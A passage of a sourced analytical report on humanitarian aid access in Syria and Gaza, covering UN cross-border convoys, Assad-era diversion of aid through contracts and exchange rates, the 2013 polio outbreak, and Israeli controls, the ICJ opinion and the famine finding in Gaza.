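No UN trucks crossed for the first three days after the earthquake. The first convoy, on 9 February, consisted of six trucks carrying shelter supplies, a delivery the UN had planned before the earthquake. Another 14 trucks followed the next day. None of the trucks carried the heavy equipment that Syrian rescuers needed. On 12 February the UN relief chief, Martin Griffiths, wrote from the border that "we have so far failed the people in north-west Syria".

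The earthquake caused part of the delay by temporarily closing Bab al-Hawa, damaging the roads leading to it and devastating the Turkish province where the UN had its hub and many of its staff. Two other crossings, Bab al-Salam and Al Ra'ee, were nearby, but the UN waited for permission to use them because the Council had removed Bab al-Salam from its list in 2020 and had never authorised Al Ra'ee.

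On 13 February, before the Council acted, President Bashar al-Assad's government agreed to open both crossings for three months. The first UN convoy through Al Ra'ee crossed on 20 February with ten trucks of shelter and medical supplies, according to Global Issues' *Syria-Türkiye* (2023). In May the government extended its permission for another three months.

The earthquake exposed a weakness in authorising crossings by name. The UN could not switch to another crossing when the road to the listed one became unusable, and changing the list required Russia's agreement. A clause allowing other crossings in an emergency might have saved a week. It is less clear how many lives it would have saved, because the UN had no large rescue force waiting at the border.

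The additional crossings helped, but perhaps less than one might expect. Between the earthquake and 21 July, the UN sent in 3,719 trucks, according to OCHA's *North-West Syria* (2023). That averages about 680 a month, fewer than had come through Bab al-Hawa alone two years earlier. A lack of money was probably one reason, since Sabbagh told the Council that donors had provided less than 12 percent of what the UN needed for Syria that year. A clearer improvement was that UN staff, who had mostly managed the work from Turkey, now visited regularly. They had made 200 trips by late August, according to UN News' *Syria-Türkiye* (2023), and could inspect clinics and warehouses themselves.

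### The votes of July 2023

The last authorisation expired on 10 July 2023. Switzerland and Brazil, which led the negotiations, first proposed extending it by twelve months, as the UN wanted. Russia would accept only six months, and on the last day Switzerland and Brazil offered nine.

On 11 July, thirteen Council members supported the nine-month draft and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it. The Council then voted on Russia's six-month draft, which only Russia and China supported. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the ten elected members abstained. The draft failed because it did not get the nine votes it needed, so the three Western votes did not count as vetoes.

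Nebenzia said that the three months in dispute were not the real problem. Russia's draft also asked for a special report on the effects of sanctions. The day before the vote, the United Arab Emirates had passed on a suggestion from Russia and Syria for six months, plus three more if Syria agreed in writing. That would have restored the requirement for Syrian consent that resolution 2165 had removed. Switzerland and Brazil left it out because they thought most members would not accept it, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight*.

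Russia bears most of the blame, since no other Council member, not even China, opposed the text. But the Western governments' position was not very strong. They objected that a six-month renewal would expire in the middle of winter, yet in July 2022 they had let the Council adopt one that ended in January. They may have expected the veto to lead to another round of bargaining, as earlier ones had. This time Russia refused even a short extension, as Nebenzia had warned it would.

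### The same road with Syria's consent

On 13 July Syria offered to let the UN use Bab al-Hawa for six months, with conditions. UN staff were not to communicate with "terrorist organizations" or the administrations linked to them, and the ICRC and the Syrian Arab Red Crescent were to supervise distribution. OCHA replied that the permission could be a lawful basis for the deliveries but that these two conditions were unacceptable. Aid workers could not operate in Idlib without talking to the people who ran it, and neither of the proposed supervisors was present there.

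Bab al-Hawa stayed closed to the UN while negotiations continued. Over the next few weeks, only 21 UN trucks crossed from Turkey, all through Bab al-Salam, compared with 99 on 10 July alone, according to Security Council Report's *Syria* (2023). The UN had rushed supplies in before the deadline, and agencies relied on these stocks.

Griffiths and Sabbagh agreed the terms in letters exchanged on 5 and 6 August. The UN kept its own cargo checks and its contacts in Idlib. It agreed only that the ICRC and the Red Crescent might become involved "when circumstances permit". Syria also extended its permission for the other two crossings and approved two cross-line routes. The first convoy of 17 trucks crossed through the reopened Bab al-Hawa on 19 September, according to Al-Monitor's *UN aid deliveries resume via rebel-held Syria border crossing* (2023). This main route had been closed to UN aid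 for ten weeks.

The aid deliveries themselves changed very little. Syria gave up, at least for the time being, the conditions that would have let it influence who received the aid. In return, it gained recognition that the UN needed its agreement, and the power to close the crossing by letting its permission expire. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Extends Humanitarian Aid Delivery Via Bab al-Hawa Crossing* reports that Syria renewed the permission for another six months and that the UN explored an open-ended one.

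However, far fewer trucks crossed after the change. The totals below come from OCHA's *Syrian Arab Republic*, a factsheet on the whole operation. The figure for late 2023 is what remains after subtracting the later years.

| Period | Legal basis | UN trucks | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2014–July 2023 | Council authorisation | 58,955 | About 550 |
| Rest of 2023 | Consent of Assad's government | 1,852 | About 320 |
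| 2024 | Consent of Assad's government until its fall in December | 807 | About 67 |
| 2025 | Consent of the new government | 3,465 | About 290 |

Fewer UN trucks crossed in the whole of 2024 than in a typical month of 2020–21. A shortage of money explains the fall better than the need for consent does. The World Food Programme, which sent three-quarters of the trucks over the life of the operation, ended its main food programme throughout Syria in January 2024 because it had run out of funds. The need for consent may also have contributed, since some donors worried that aid would be easier to divert without the Council's monitoring.

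### After Assad

In December 2024 a rebel offensive led by HTS overthrew Assad. HTS, which had controlled the Syrian side of Bab al-Hawa, now led the government whose consent the UN needed, and there was no longer a front line between Idlib and Damascus. On 31 December, 21 trucks brought in food for 175,000 people, and OCHA reported no impediments, according to UN News' *Aid trucks deliver food to northwest Syria* (2024).

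Traffic recovered quickly. UN Geneva (2025) reported in February 2025 that nearly 400 trucks had crossed since the start of the year, five times as many as in the same period of 2024. Over all of 2025, trucks carried more than 79,000 tonnes of supplies, which helped an average of about 399,000 people a month and could now go to people across Syria.

The UN closed the Turkish operation on 31 December 2025 and announced the closure in May 2026, according to UN News' *UN winds down Türkiye-Syria aid route, after more than 65,000 lifesaving journeys* (2026). Since 2014, 65,079 trucks had crossed, most of them from Turkey. The border had reopened to commercial traffic, so aid agencies could bring in supplies as ordinary cargo and no longer needed a separate system for moving and inspecting them. OCHA's fund for cross-border work also closed.

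Hunger continued after the operation ended. In 2026 the UN estimated that more than 13 million Syrians needed food aid, according to Middle East Online's *Syria aid lifeline from Turkey closes as UN pivots to post-war recovery*. According to a forecast on ReliefWeb, crisis levels of hunger would remain widespread in the north-west and north-east until at least September 2026 because of the weather and the economy.

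## How the Syrian government captured aid given with its consent

The UN spent most of its Syria aid money in areas held by Bashar al-Assad's government, with the government's consent, rather than on truck deliveries from Turkey. The government used its control of permits, local partners, contracts and currency to take some of this money and steer aid towards people it considered loyal.

### Visas, permits and approved partners

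An aid agency in government-held Syria needed visas for its foreign staff, approval for its projects and the foreign ministry's permission for each field visit. Human Rights Watch's *Rigging the System* (2019), based partly on 33 interviews with aid workers and others, describes how officials used these requirements. Four aid workers said the government refused or ignored more than half of their requests to visit projects, without giving reasons. One organisation had the social affairs ministry's approval to provide legal aid through local lawyers. The foreign ministry objected at a meeting and cancelled the foreign staff's visas the next day, which ended the project.

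Agencies became very cautious. One agency could not get permission to visit its project in the coastal province of Latakia. An employee from the area offered to go unofficially, but the agency refused because it feared the government would find out and expel it. It continued the project without being able to check whether any work was being done.

Agencies also had to work through a ministry or a local organisation vetted by the intelligence services. Twelve of the 13 organisations that Human Rights Watch spoke to used the Syrian Arab Red Crescent or the Syria Trust for Development, founded by Assad's wife, Asma. The Red Crescent had kept some independence until 2011, when the government froze its internal elections. *UN Humanitarian Operations in Syria 2021-2022* (Shaar, Alkamcha and colleagues, 2024) reports that a businessman with no known background in relief became its president in 2016.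 The Red Crescent told Human Rights Watch that it based its projects only on humanitarian need and that it had dismissed people over a "few cases of breaches" of its principles. It did not address its dealings with the security services.

One UN agency hired a group founded by a member of the National Defense Forces, a pro-government militia, although the agency's own specialist had warned against doing so. Six months later, the agency made a rare monitoring visit and found that the group had taken the money, done none of the work and forged the signatures of the people it was supposed to help.

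### Control over who received aid

Project approvals gave the government a say in where aid went. An agency would offer to repair schools in one district, officials would propose another, and the two sides would bargain. "In Syria, you barter with the government for projects, everyone knows this," one aid worker told Human Rights Watch. The government also prevented agencies from fully assessing needs, so agencies had little evidence to argue from.

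The Syrian army retook Harasta and Douma, two towns near Damascus, in 2018. According to UN data from that autumn, 629 people were in need in Harasta and 94,000 in Douma, but an aid monitor said that Douma received only a fraction of the rehabilitation support that went to Harasta. Experts thought this was largely because most people in Douma had lived under a rebel group and refused to leave, while Harasta's residents had mostly returned from pro-government areas. Human Rights Watch could not check the monitor's claim because published spending data were not detailed enough, but visitors to Douma saw no clear sign of aid apart from two Red Cross water tanks.

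Staff of local partner organisations said the intelligence services could demand lists of aid recipients at any time. These services detained and tortured people they suspected of opposing the government, so a list of people receiving food parcels could put them in danger.

The intelligence services also inspected convoys bound for opposition areas and took medical supplies off them. Government memos published in 2019, which Shaar and colleagues quote, ordered intelligence agencies to work with the Red Crescent to "select the types of aid that will be allowed" into those areas. Removing medical supplies was therefore at least partly government policy. Some of it was ordinary theft. A former Red Crescent employee said he had seen colleagues and senior intelligence officers steal supplies together and resell them.

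### The polio outbreak in Deir ez-Zor

In December 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced a campaign with Syria's health ministry and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, to vaccinate about 2.5 million children against polio. The campaign left out one of Syria's 14 provinces, the largely rebel-held Deir ez-Zor, on the grounds that "the majority of its residents have relocated". WHO data showed that more than 600,000 children under 15 had been living there that year, according to a Reuters investigation published in The National, *Syria region where polio found excluded from vaccination drive*. Polio returned to Syria in 2013 after more than a decade's absence. Of the 36 confirmed cases, 25 were in Deir ez-Zor, according to *Response to a Large Polio Outbreak in a Setting of Conflict* (Mbaeyi, Ryan and colleagues, 2017).

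Annie Sparrow, a paediatrician who trained Syrian doctors in Turkey, called Syria's polio epidemic a "man-made outbreak" in an interview with The Global Observatory. She said the government had withheld vaccines from areas it considered unsympathetic and that its forces had destroyed clinics there. She also blamed the UN for deferring to the government. In *Syria's Polio Epidemic*, Sparrow (2014) described the UN's vaccination programme as "fully orchestrated by the Syrian government". According to McBain (2014), the researchers Adam Coutts and Fouad Fouad noted that WHO had its office in the health ministry's building and employed former government staff.

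Aylward and Alwan (2014), two senior WHO officials, replied to Coutts, Fouad and other critics with *Polio in Syria*, published in The Lancet. They wrote that WHO and its partners had supported at least five vaccination campaigns in Syria between March 2011 and the end of 2012, and that insecurity had merely delayed the campaign in Deir ez-Zor by a month. WHO had given a different reason in December 2012. The delayed campaign reportedly reached 67,000 children under five, about half of those in the province by outside researchers' estimate.

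Leaving out Deir ez-Zor probably mattered less than it seems. By Aylward and Alwan's count, the campaign reached 1.5 million children nationwide, or about 60 percent of the original target, so Deir ez-Zor was not far behind the rest of the country. The collapse of routine vaccination was a bigger problem. The share of infants who received three doses fell from 83 percent in 2010 to about half in 2012–14, and 58 percent of the children who caught polio in the outbreak had never had a dose. The war would have disrupted vaccination under any government, but attacks on clinics made the disruption much worse. Sparrow's case against the government is therefore stronger than the case against WHO over one campaign.

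Sparrow's other complaint about WHO, that it did not support vaccination from across the Turkish border, is harder to answer. WHO and UNICEF held that their mandates did not let them do so without the Syrian government's consent. Opposition groups and Syrian doctors formed their own task force and obtained vaccine with Turkey's help. Sparrow wrote in The New York Review of Books that the task force's 8,000 health workers reached more than 1.25 million children in each of seven rounds from January 2014. In Hama they hid vaccine in canisters on a milk truck to get it past checkpoints.

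WHO did buy a million doses in December 2013 for three international charities to use in the north. According to Sparrow, none could run a campaign there, so the doses sat in warehouses until two of them gave theirs to the task force. The third, Save the Children, disputed her account of what happened to its share.

The last confirmed polio case in Syria began in January 2014, the same month as the task force's first vaccination round, so government-approved campaigns and the usual winter lull in polio must have helped end the outbreak. But the task force showed that large-scale vaccination of children was possible without the government's consent, six months before the Security Council allowed UN agencies to support such work openly.

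### Contracts for connected companies

UN agencies bought food, hotel rooms, office supplies and security from Syrian companies, many of which had close ties to the government. In 2022, two Syrian research groups, the Syrian Legal Development Programme and the Observatory of Political and Economic Networks, published a study of the UN's 100 largest known private or part-private suppliers in Syria. These companies received about $294 million in 2019 and 2020. The shares of spending below come from OCCRP's *Millions in UN Funding Flow to War Profiteers and Human Rights Abusers* (2022), and the definitions come from Shaar and colleagues' follow-up.

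| Risk to human rights | Examples of what put a supplier in this group | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | It was a front for someone involved in abuses, supported the armed forces, or worked in private security | 36% |
| High | It had several state contracts or a monopoly, or an owner sat in parliament | 10% |
| Medium | It was a wholesaler, started after 2011 with a lot of capital, or had no public information about it | 30% |
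| Low | Researchers found none of the warning signs | 23% |

About $137 million went to companies in the top two groups. One of these companies received over $1 million from two UN agencies and was run by a commander in the National Defense Forces, the militia that took part in a 2013 massacre in the Damascus district of Tadamon.

The researchers treated a "high" risk rating as a reason for further checks, not as proof of wrongdoing, and they rated every private security firm as very high risk. The study therefore does not show that nearly half the money went to human rights abusers. Assad's relatives and allies dominated the economy, so a large company would have found it hard to avoid all the warning signs. But the UN made outside checks harder by withholding the names of suppliers that received 18 percent of its spending in Syria in those two years.

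Shaar and colleagues repeated the analysis for 2021–22 and found that the share going to the top two groups had risen to 52 percent. The share going to companies at least partly owned by people under Western sanctions rose from 23 to 31 percent. Nearly half of that 31 percent went to a single olive oil company, one of whose owners the EU removed from its sanctions list in 2023. Without that company, the share would have been about 17 percent.

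These studies also cover a small part of aid spending. In 2022 the UN bought about $141 million of goods and services inside Syria, while Syria's humanitarian response plan received over $2.6 billion. Much of the rest paid for goods from abroad, salaries and grants to local partners, which are harder for outsiders to trace.

### A security firm owned by the intelligence services

One of these suppliers, the security company Shorouk, guarded UN offices in Syria, including the headquarters at the Four Seasons Hotel in Damascus. UN agencies paid it at least $11 million between 2014 and 2024. In December 2025, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) reported that Shorouk secretly belonged to the General Intelligence Directorate, whose officers tortured prisoners. The report drew on documents that journalists obtained after Assad fell in December 2024.

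The evidence of ownership comes from about three dozen documents, many of them internal company files, which a source obtained in the chaos after the government fell. In June 2019 Shorouk sent the directorate a cheque for 50 million Syrian pounds, about $100,000, as its "profit share". In a 2021 letter, the company's manager, Wael al-Haou, asked the directorate for help with weapons permits and described Shorouk as "the only company owned and controlled" by it. Al-Haou now denies this and says he was paying protection money. Protection money might explain the cheque, but it does not fit well with his letter.

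A larger collection of government records, which the journalists call the Damascus Dossier, shows how officials protected these contracts. In August 2022 a committee of intelligence officers learned that the UN was reconsidering its use of Shorouk and called this a threat to national security. They recommended telling the UN that the security firms had no ties to the state and that the UN had to hire Syrian companies. If the UN tried to bring in a foreign firm, the government could refuse visas to its guards. The foreign minister, Faisal Mekdad, wrote that the Syrian companies were useful for watching UN employees, some of whom he suspected of spying.

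Human Rights Watch and the Syrian Legal Development Programme had warned the UN about Shorouk earlier that year. The UN told ICIJ that it had carried out extra checks but found no "official documents or verifiable evidence" of who owned the company. It also said that the government had revoked other firms' licences during the 2022 bidding, leaving only Shorouk and a second company with reported government ties. The UN said it had found no incident of guards spying on its staff.

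The defence that agencies lacked alternatives is fairly convincing for 2022, because the government had deliberately limited their options, but less so for earlier years. After Assad fell and sanctions eased, the World Food Programme went from about 40 suppliers to more than 300, which suggests that agencies used a wider choice of suppliers when they had one. But UN agencies paid about $10 million in 2025 to at least 11 companies with reported links to the old government, including $1.6 million to Shorouk, according to ICIJ's *Companies once tied to Assad kept winning UN contracts* (2026).

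### The forced exchange rate

The UN paid for the security contracts in dollars, which the central bank changed into Syrian pounds at an official rate far below the market rate. In his memo, Mekdad cited this as another benefit of the contracts: "This means that the state treasury benefits from the transfer of these salaries."

The same thing happened whenever an agency needed Syrian pounds. Natasha Hall, Karam Shaar and Munqeth Othman Agha explained the system in *How the Assad Regime Systematically Diverts Tens of Millions in Aid*, a 2021 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The table applies their exchange rates to a payment of $1,000. The market rate for September is calculated from the 32 percent gap they report between the two rates.

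| | March 2021 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars paid in | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Official rate, pounds per dollar | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Pounds received | 1,500,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Market rate, pounds per dollar | 4,700 | About 3,700 |
| Value at the market rate | $319 | $680 |
| Share lost | 68% | 32% |

The share lost is one minus the ratio of the official exchange rate to the market rate, so it grew whenever the pound fell and the central bank did not adjust the official rate. The loss shrank in 2021 after the UN reportedly negotiated a better rate.

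To estimate the total, Hall, Shaar and Agha went through all 779 entries for Syria in the UN's procurement database for 2019 and 2020. They used the contractors' locations to identify contracts that agencies had probably paid in pounds. These contracts came to at least $113 million in 2020, and about $60 million of that was lost in the exchange. The loss over both years was about $100 million.

That figure is probably too low for the UN as a whole, because it leaves out salaries, cash handouts and suppliers whose names the UN withheld. Shaar later told OCCRP that the UN had exchanged some $340 million in 2020, on average at half the market rate, which means a loss of $170 million. But the calculation assumes that agencies could have bought all their pounds at the black-market rate. Purchases on that scale would have pushed the pound up, so the agencies would have got somewhat fewer pounds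 for their dollars.

According to the 2021 article, the government diverted nearly 51 cents of every aid dollar spent in Syria. This can only apply to dollars changed into Syrian pounds, since the exchange rate did not affect food bought abroad. Donors were giving around $2.5 billion a year, so even a loss of $170 million would be about 7 percent of the total. The treasury may not have received all of that money, because private banks had to sell half of their dollars to the central bank and it is unclear who gained from the rest.

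### The agencies' defence and their bargaining power

The agencies' best argument for staying was that about two-thirds of Syria's population lived in government-held areas. If the government had expelled the UN, nobody else could have fed these people on the same scale, and trucks from Turkey could not have reached most of them. Even the harshest critics accepted this argument. Human Rights Watch supported continued aid to government areas, and Shaar and colleagues asked donors to maintain or increase it, but these critics wanted the UN to bargain harder with the government.

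The agencies probably had more bargaining power than they used. The Syrian government was short of foreign currency and would have lost dollars by expelling them, and its intelligence officers were alarmed about losing even a security contract. The gap between the official and market exchange rates narrowed from September 2023, after donors and the UN jointly pressed the government. Human Rights Watch had suggested in 2019 that donors pool their money and set common conditions, because the government was exploiting individual agencies' fear of losing access.

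Some UN officials defended the existing arrangements. Hall (2022) argued in *Rescuing Aid in Syria* that global efforts to help Syrians were increasingly strengthening the government. A senior UN official in Damascus responded by warning leaders of the think tank that published the report that such work could damage its authors' reputations as well as the UN's, according to an email ICIJ obtained.

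There is little sign that the cross-border route strengthened the UN's position in Damascus, even though it prevented the government from cutting off all aid to its opponents. The exchange-rate losses and the removal of medical supplies from convoys both happened while the Security Council's authorisation was in force. The UN reportedly won a better exchange rate in 2021, during that period, but the gap narrowed again from September 2023, after the authorisation had lapsed, so the UN could win such concessions without it. The route gave the UN another way to reach Idlib, but not Homs or Damascus, so it did not help in disputes over visas there. It may even have weakened the UN's position, because Russia, Syria's main ally, kept threatening to close the route, which gave the UN a reason not to provoke it.

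The route did help in negotiations about the north-west itself. In August 2023 Syria dropped its demand that the UN stop talking to the authorities in Idlib. By then the UN had been working there on its own terms for nine years.

### Diversion in opposition-held areas

Armed groups also took aid. Sparrow reported that the Islamic State seized aid convoys and kidnapped health workers in 2013 and 2014. In November 2024, American prosecutors charged the head of a charity's Syrian office with diverting more than $9 million in US-funded aid to armed groups, including the Nusra Front, the forerunner of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham.

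Shaar and colleagues write that diversion occurred "to a lesser extent" outside government areas, but they studied only government areas because more data were available there. The UN managed its work in the north-west mostly from Turkey, so it could have missed a good deal of theft. Still, the government had ways to take aid that no armed group in Idlib could match, including a central bank and the power to refuse visas. The government therefore probably took more, but nobody has measured the difference.

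## Gaza: aid by land, sea and air under Israeli control

Israel controls almost everything that enters Gaza, although Gaza is not Israeli territory. The closest thing Gaza has to a host government is the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank and wants the aid to come in. It lost Gaza in 2007 to Hamas, an Islamist armed group. Israel had withdrawn its soldiers and settlers in 2005 but kept control of the borders, coast and airspace. The Rafah crossing from Egypt was the only partial exception until Israeli troops took the Gazan side on 7 May 2024.

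Israel therefore can't cite sovereignty over Gaza to refuse aid, as Syria did with Idlib. It objects as a party to a war, arguing that Hamas uses aid to keep fighting. Hamas and other groups killed more than 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023 and abducted 251. Israel's campaign in Gaza has since killed tens of thousands of civilians.

### The occupying power's duty to agree

Under Article 59 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, an occupying power "shall agree to relief schemes" if any part of the occupied population is "inadequately supplied", and must support those schemes with all the means it has. In an advisory opinion on Israel's duties, the International Court of Justice (2025) called this obligation "unconditional". The article mentions food, medicine and clothing, but the judges treated these as examples and added water, shelter and fuel.

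The occupying power keeps the usual rights to inspect relief and choose who delivers it, but the organisations it accepts must together supply enough. Other articles of the Convention require the occupying power to provide food and medical supplies itself as far as its means allow, so it cannot rely on charities alone.

Israel denies that it is an occupying power in much of Gaza. It says it has no effective control where Hamas keeps a security presence, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. The judges held that Israel's duties grow with its degree of control, and that this control had increased greatly since October 2023. They cited the army's hold on large parts of the territory and Israel's blocking of all aid from 2 March to 18 May 2025. The blocking of aid is weak evidence by itself, because a besieging army can keep all aid out of a city without occupying it. The army's hold on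 territory is much better evidence, but it leaves some doubt about the areas the army did not hold, and the institute notes that the opinion does not fully settle whether Israel occupies all of Gaza.

Winning this argument would give Israel only some freedom, because the judges also held that customary law obliges every party to a war to let impartial relief through, subject to a limited right of control. But Israel could then try to rely on the older exceptions in Article 23, which Article 59 does not contain.

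Israel's broader defence was that it acted for security reasons. The judges accepted that some rules allow for security concerns but refused to treat security as a general exception. An occupying power can impose temporary restrictions for urgent security reasons, but it may never suspend all humanitarian activity.

### The orders of 2024 and the dispute over UNRWA

The Court had already given Israel binding orders about aid in a separate case, in which South Africa accuses Israel of genocide. These were provisional measures, which protect rights plausibly at stake until the judges decide the case. In January 2024 the Court ordered Israel to enable urgently needed aid. In March it ordered Israel to cooperate fully with the UN and open more land crossings, and in May to keep Rafah open for aid. Rafah stayed closed to aid trucks, and the Court cannot enforce its orders.

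The advisory opinion of October 2025 is not binding. The General Assembly asked for it after Israel's parliament passed two laws against UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. One law forbade Israeli officials to have any contact with the agency. Before the war, UNRWA taught around 300,000 children in Gaza and treated some 900,000 patients.

Israel told the Court that at least 1,462 UNRWA employees in Gaza, nearly 12 percent, belonged to Hamas or other armed groups. The UN had investigated 19 staff members and dismissed nine who might have taken part in the October attacks. The judges found Israel's larger claim unsubstantiated, which leaves open whether Hamas had influence over the agency. They also saw no evidence that the agency had discriminated in distributing aid. They relied heavily on the UN's investigation and on a review the UN had commissioned, and Israel objected that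 neither had addressed its concerns.

The judges' practical argument is stronger. Even if Israel was entitled to replace UNRWA, it had no replacement ready and let in nothing for more than ten weeks. The judges concluded, by ten votes to one, that Israel must accept relief from the UN, including UNRWA. Israel rejected the opinion and said it would not work with an agency it called "infested with terror activities", as The Wire reported.

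The evidence that Hamas stole aid is thin. In July 2025 Reuters reported on an internal USAID analysis of 156 cases of lost or stolen American-funded supplies in Gaza. The analysts found no evidence that Hamas had systematically taken them, although in many cases nobody knew who the thieves were. Hamas has probably made more money from taxing traders than from stealing aid. Either kind of diversion is a good reason to search trucks and monitor deliveries, but not to stop food for two million people.

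### How a truckload reaches people

A consignment of tents from Egypt has to pass five stages, and Israel can stop it at each of them.

1. **Approval.** Israel must accept both the organisation and the goods. Between 10 and 21 October 2025, just after a ceasefire, it rejected 99 requests from international charities because they were "not authorised", according to Norwegian Refugee Council figures that a British MP quoted in Westminster Brief. Israel also restricts "dual-use" goods, which could have a military purpose. Aid workers have complained that these include generators, water pipes and even tent poles.
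2. **Inspection.** Israeli officials scan the cargo and can send back a whole truck because of one item.
3. **Crossing.** Drivers unload at Kerem Shalom, where Gaza, Egypt and Israel meet, and other trucks take the goods on.
4. **Collection.** Drivers inside Gaza need the army's permission to approach the crossing, and a route the army has agreed to.
5. **Delivery.** The trucks drive through ruined streets, past soldiers, armed gangs and crowds of hungry people.

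In the last week of November 2026, workers unloaded 290 of the 384 trucks that agencies had listed for entry, according to OCHA's *Humanitarian Situation Report* (2026) of 3 December. The other 94, about a quarter, were not unloaded that week.

The fourth stage caused the most bitter arguments. In July 2025 Israel showed journalists hundreds of truckloads waiting inside the Gaza fence and blamed the UN for not collecting them. The UN replied that the army delayed its drivers or sent them along dangerous roads. Israel told the Court that the UN had made matters worse by refusing military escorts. But an escort from one side in a war can make a convoy a target for the other, and soldiers driving into a hungry crowd may start shooting.

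Most of the losses came in the last stage of delivery. In November 2024 looters emptied 98 of the 109 trucks in a convoy. Between 19 May and 1 August 2025 the UN collected about 2,010 truckloads, and crowds or armed men stopped 1,753 of them. People presumably ate much of that food, but the strongest got it first. Looting had almost stopped during the ceasefire of early 2025, when food was plentiful and stealing it was less profitable. Restricting aid because gangs steal it therefore probably leads to more theft.

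### How much entered, and why the counts differ

| Period | Trucks per day | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2023 | About 500 on working days | UN, including commercial goods |
| 9–20 October 2023 | None | Israel had declared a complete siege |
| February–April 2024 | About 100, rising to 190 | UN |
| October 2024 | 30 to 40 | UN |
| 19 January–1 March 2025 (ceasefire) | About 600 | Israel |
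| 2 March–18 May 2025 | None | UN, accepted by the Court |
| 19 May–1 August 2025 | About 27 | Loads the UN collected, most of which never arrived |
| March–October 2026 (ceasefire) | About 290 | Israeli military data, disputed by the agency that supplied them |
| November 2026 | About 47 | UN, relief agencies' cargo only |

Israel and the UN often count different things. Israel's totals include goods for shops and aid from foreign governments, while the UN now counts only cargo for its own agencies and their partners. Israel also counts a truck when it enters, but the UN has often counted one only when its drivers collected the load, which could be days later. The totals for October 2026, just over 6,500 trucks in the Israeli data and 2,198 in the UN's, could therefore both be right.

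Israeli figures also conflict. The ceasefire that began in October 2025 provides for 4,200 trucks a week, or about 18,200 a month. According to Israel National News' *IDF* (2026), the army said in August 2026 that some 600 trucks were entering every day, which would meet the target. But Haaretz obtained monthly counts that COGAT, the Israeli military body in charge of the crossings, had given to an American-led coordination centre. These show only about 10,000 trucks that August, according to Gaza Herald's *Israeli Data Reveals Gaza Aid Deliveries Fall Far Short of Ceasefire Commitments* (2026). Over eight months, the counts total some 71,000 trucks, slightly less than half of what the ceasefire required.

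COGAT called the findings inaccurate. It has also stopped publishing detailed monthly totals, so nobody outside can easily check its objection.

### The famine finding of August 2025

On 22 August 2025 the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a group of UN agencies and other organisations that grades hunger, concluded that there was famine in the area around Gaza City. The IPC defines famine by three thresholds. At least one household in five must face an extreme lack of food. At least 30 percent of young children must be acutely malnourished by weight and height, or 15 percent by upper-arm measurement. At least two people in every 10,000 must be dying each day from hunger, alone or combined with disease. Analysts can also declare a famine if two thresholds have clearly been passed and the wider evidence suggests that the third has been too.

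In Gaza the IPC's analysts had surveys of households and arm measurements of children, but they had to infer the death rate. Israel called their report "methodologically flawed" and its conclusions "predetermined". It accused the IPC of halving the threshold for child malnutrition and leaving out measurements that would have lowered the result. The IPC did not halve the threshold, since the arm measurement and its 15 percent threshold were already in its rules. The claim of bias is also hard to reconcile with the IPC review committee's finding in June 2024 that the evidence did not show famine in northern Gaza.

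Israel's argument about deaths was stronger. In an area of some 900,000 people, the famine threshold is about 180 deaths a day. OCHA had recorded 204 deaths from malnutrition in the whole of Gaza since 1 July, or about four a day. The true number was surely higher, because hunger mostly kills through disease and Gaza's health system could not record every death. Still, the analysts had strong evidence of hunger and malnutrition but not of mass deaths.

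Article 59 applies when people are "inadequately supplied", even if there is no famine. The Court easily found that this was true in Gaza, based on reports of hunger, missing medicines and undrinkable water. In December 2025, two months into the ceasefire, the IPC found that famine had ended but that about 1.6 million people still faced acute food shortages.

### Air drops, the Cyprus route and the American pier

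Foreign governments that could not get enough trucks through the crossings into Gaza tried to deliver aid by air or sea. In the table, a truckload is 15 tonnes.

| Route | Amount delivered | Truckloads | Israel's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| British air drops, 2024 | 110 tonnes in 11 flights | About 7 | Approved the flights |
| Ships from Cyprus, March–April 2024 | About 300 tonnes | About 20 | Inspected the cargo and let the ships through |
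| American floating pier, May–July 2024 | About 8,800 tonnes | About 590 | Inspected the cargo and held the beach |
| Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, 2025 | 187 million meals, by its own count | About 2,100 | Backed the scheme and controlled the land around its sites |
| Activist flotillas, 2025 | Nothing | 0 | Stopped the boats |

The ceasefire terms call for 600 trucks a day. The pier therefore delivered about a day's worth of aid in its whole existence.

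Jordan, the United States, Britain and others dropped food by parachute in the first half of 2024, and several countries did so again in the summer of 2025. UNRWA's head, Philippe Lazzarini, said that air drops cost at least 100 times as much as trucks, and that a truck carried twice as much as a plane. In March 2024 a parachute failed and pallets killed five people in Gaza City, and twelve people drowned while trying to reach packages in the sea. Necessity is most persuasive as a legal defence for air drops, but these governments did not need it because Israel had agreed to the flights.

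The first ship from Cyprus brought about 200 tonnes of food in March 2024, and the charity World Central Kitchen unloaded it at a jetty built from rubble. On 1 April, Israeli drones hit all three cars carrying the charity's staff and killed seven people as they drove away from a warehouse where they had left about 100 tonnes from a second shipment. The charity had agreed the route with the Israeli army, which called the strike a grave mistake. The remaining ships turned back to Cyprus with about 240 tonnes on board.

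In March 2024 President Joe Biden announced a pier to bring aid into Gaza, and American troops attached it to the shore on 16 May. Waves broke it within about ten days, and it worked for only about 20 days before the military abandoned it in July. It cost roughly $230 million, or around $390,000 for each truckload delivered. More than 60 American service members were injured, and one later died.

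Trucks still had to carry aid from the beach through areas where the army controlled movement, so the pier did not avoid the problems on land. USAID's inspector general found that the pier was planned to feed 500,000 people a month for three months but brought in enough for 450,000 people for one month. Some USAID staff had also worried that it would distract the US government from pressing Israel to open more land crossings. That criticism seems fair, because the United States was Israel's main arms supplier and a few more trucks a day through an existing gate would soon have brought in more aid than the pier.

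### The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation

In May 2025 Israel introduced its own aid system. Private American contractors guarded four distribution sites, mostly in the south, for the newly created Gaza Humanitarian Foundation. Israel said this would keep food away from Hamas. The UN and most aid organisations refused to take part because people had to walk long distances through a war zone to reach food, and because one side in the war had designed the system. Before the sites opened, 27 donors had defended the UN's way of working in the *Joint donor statement on humanitarian aid to Gaza*, published by the UK government.

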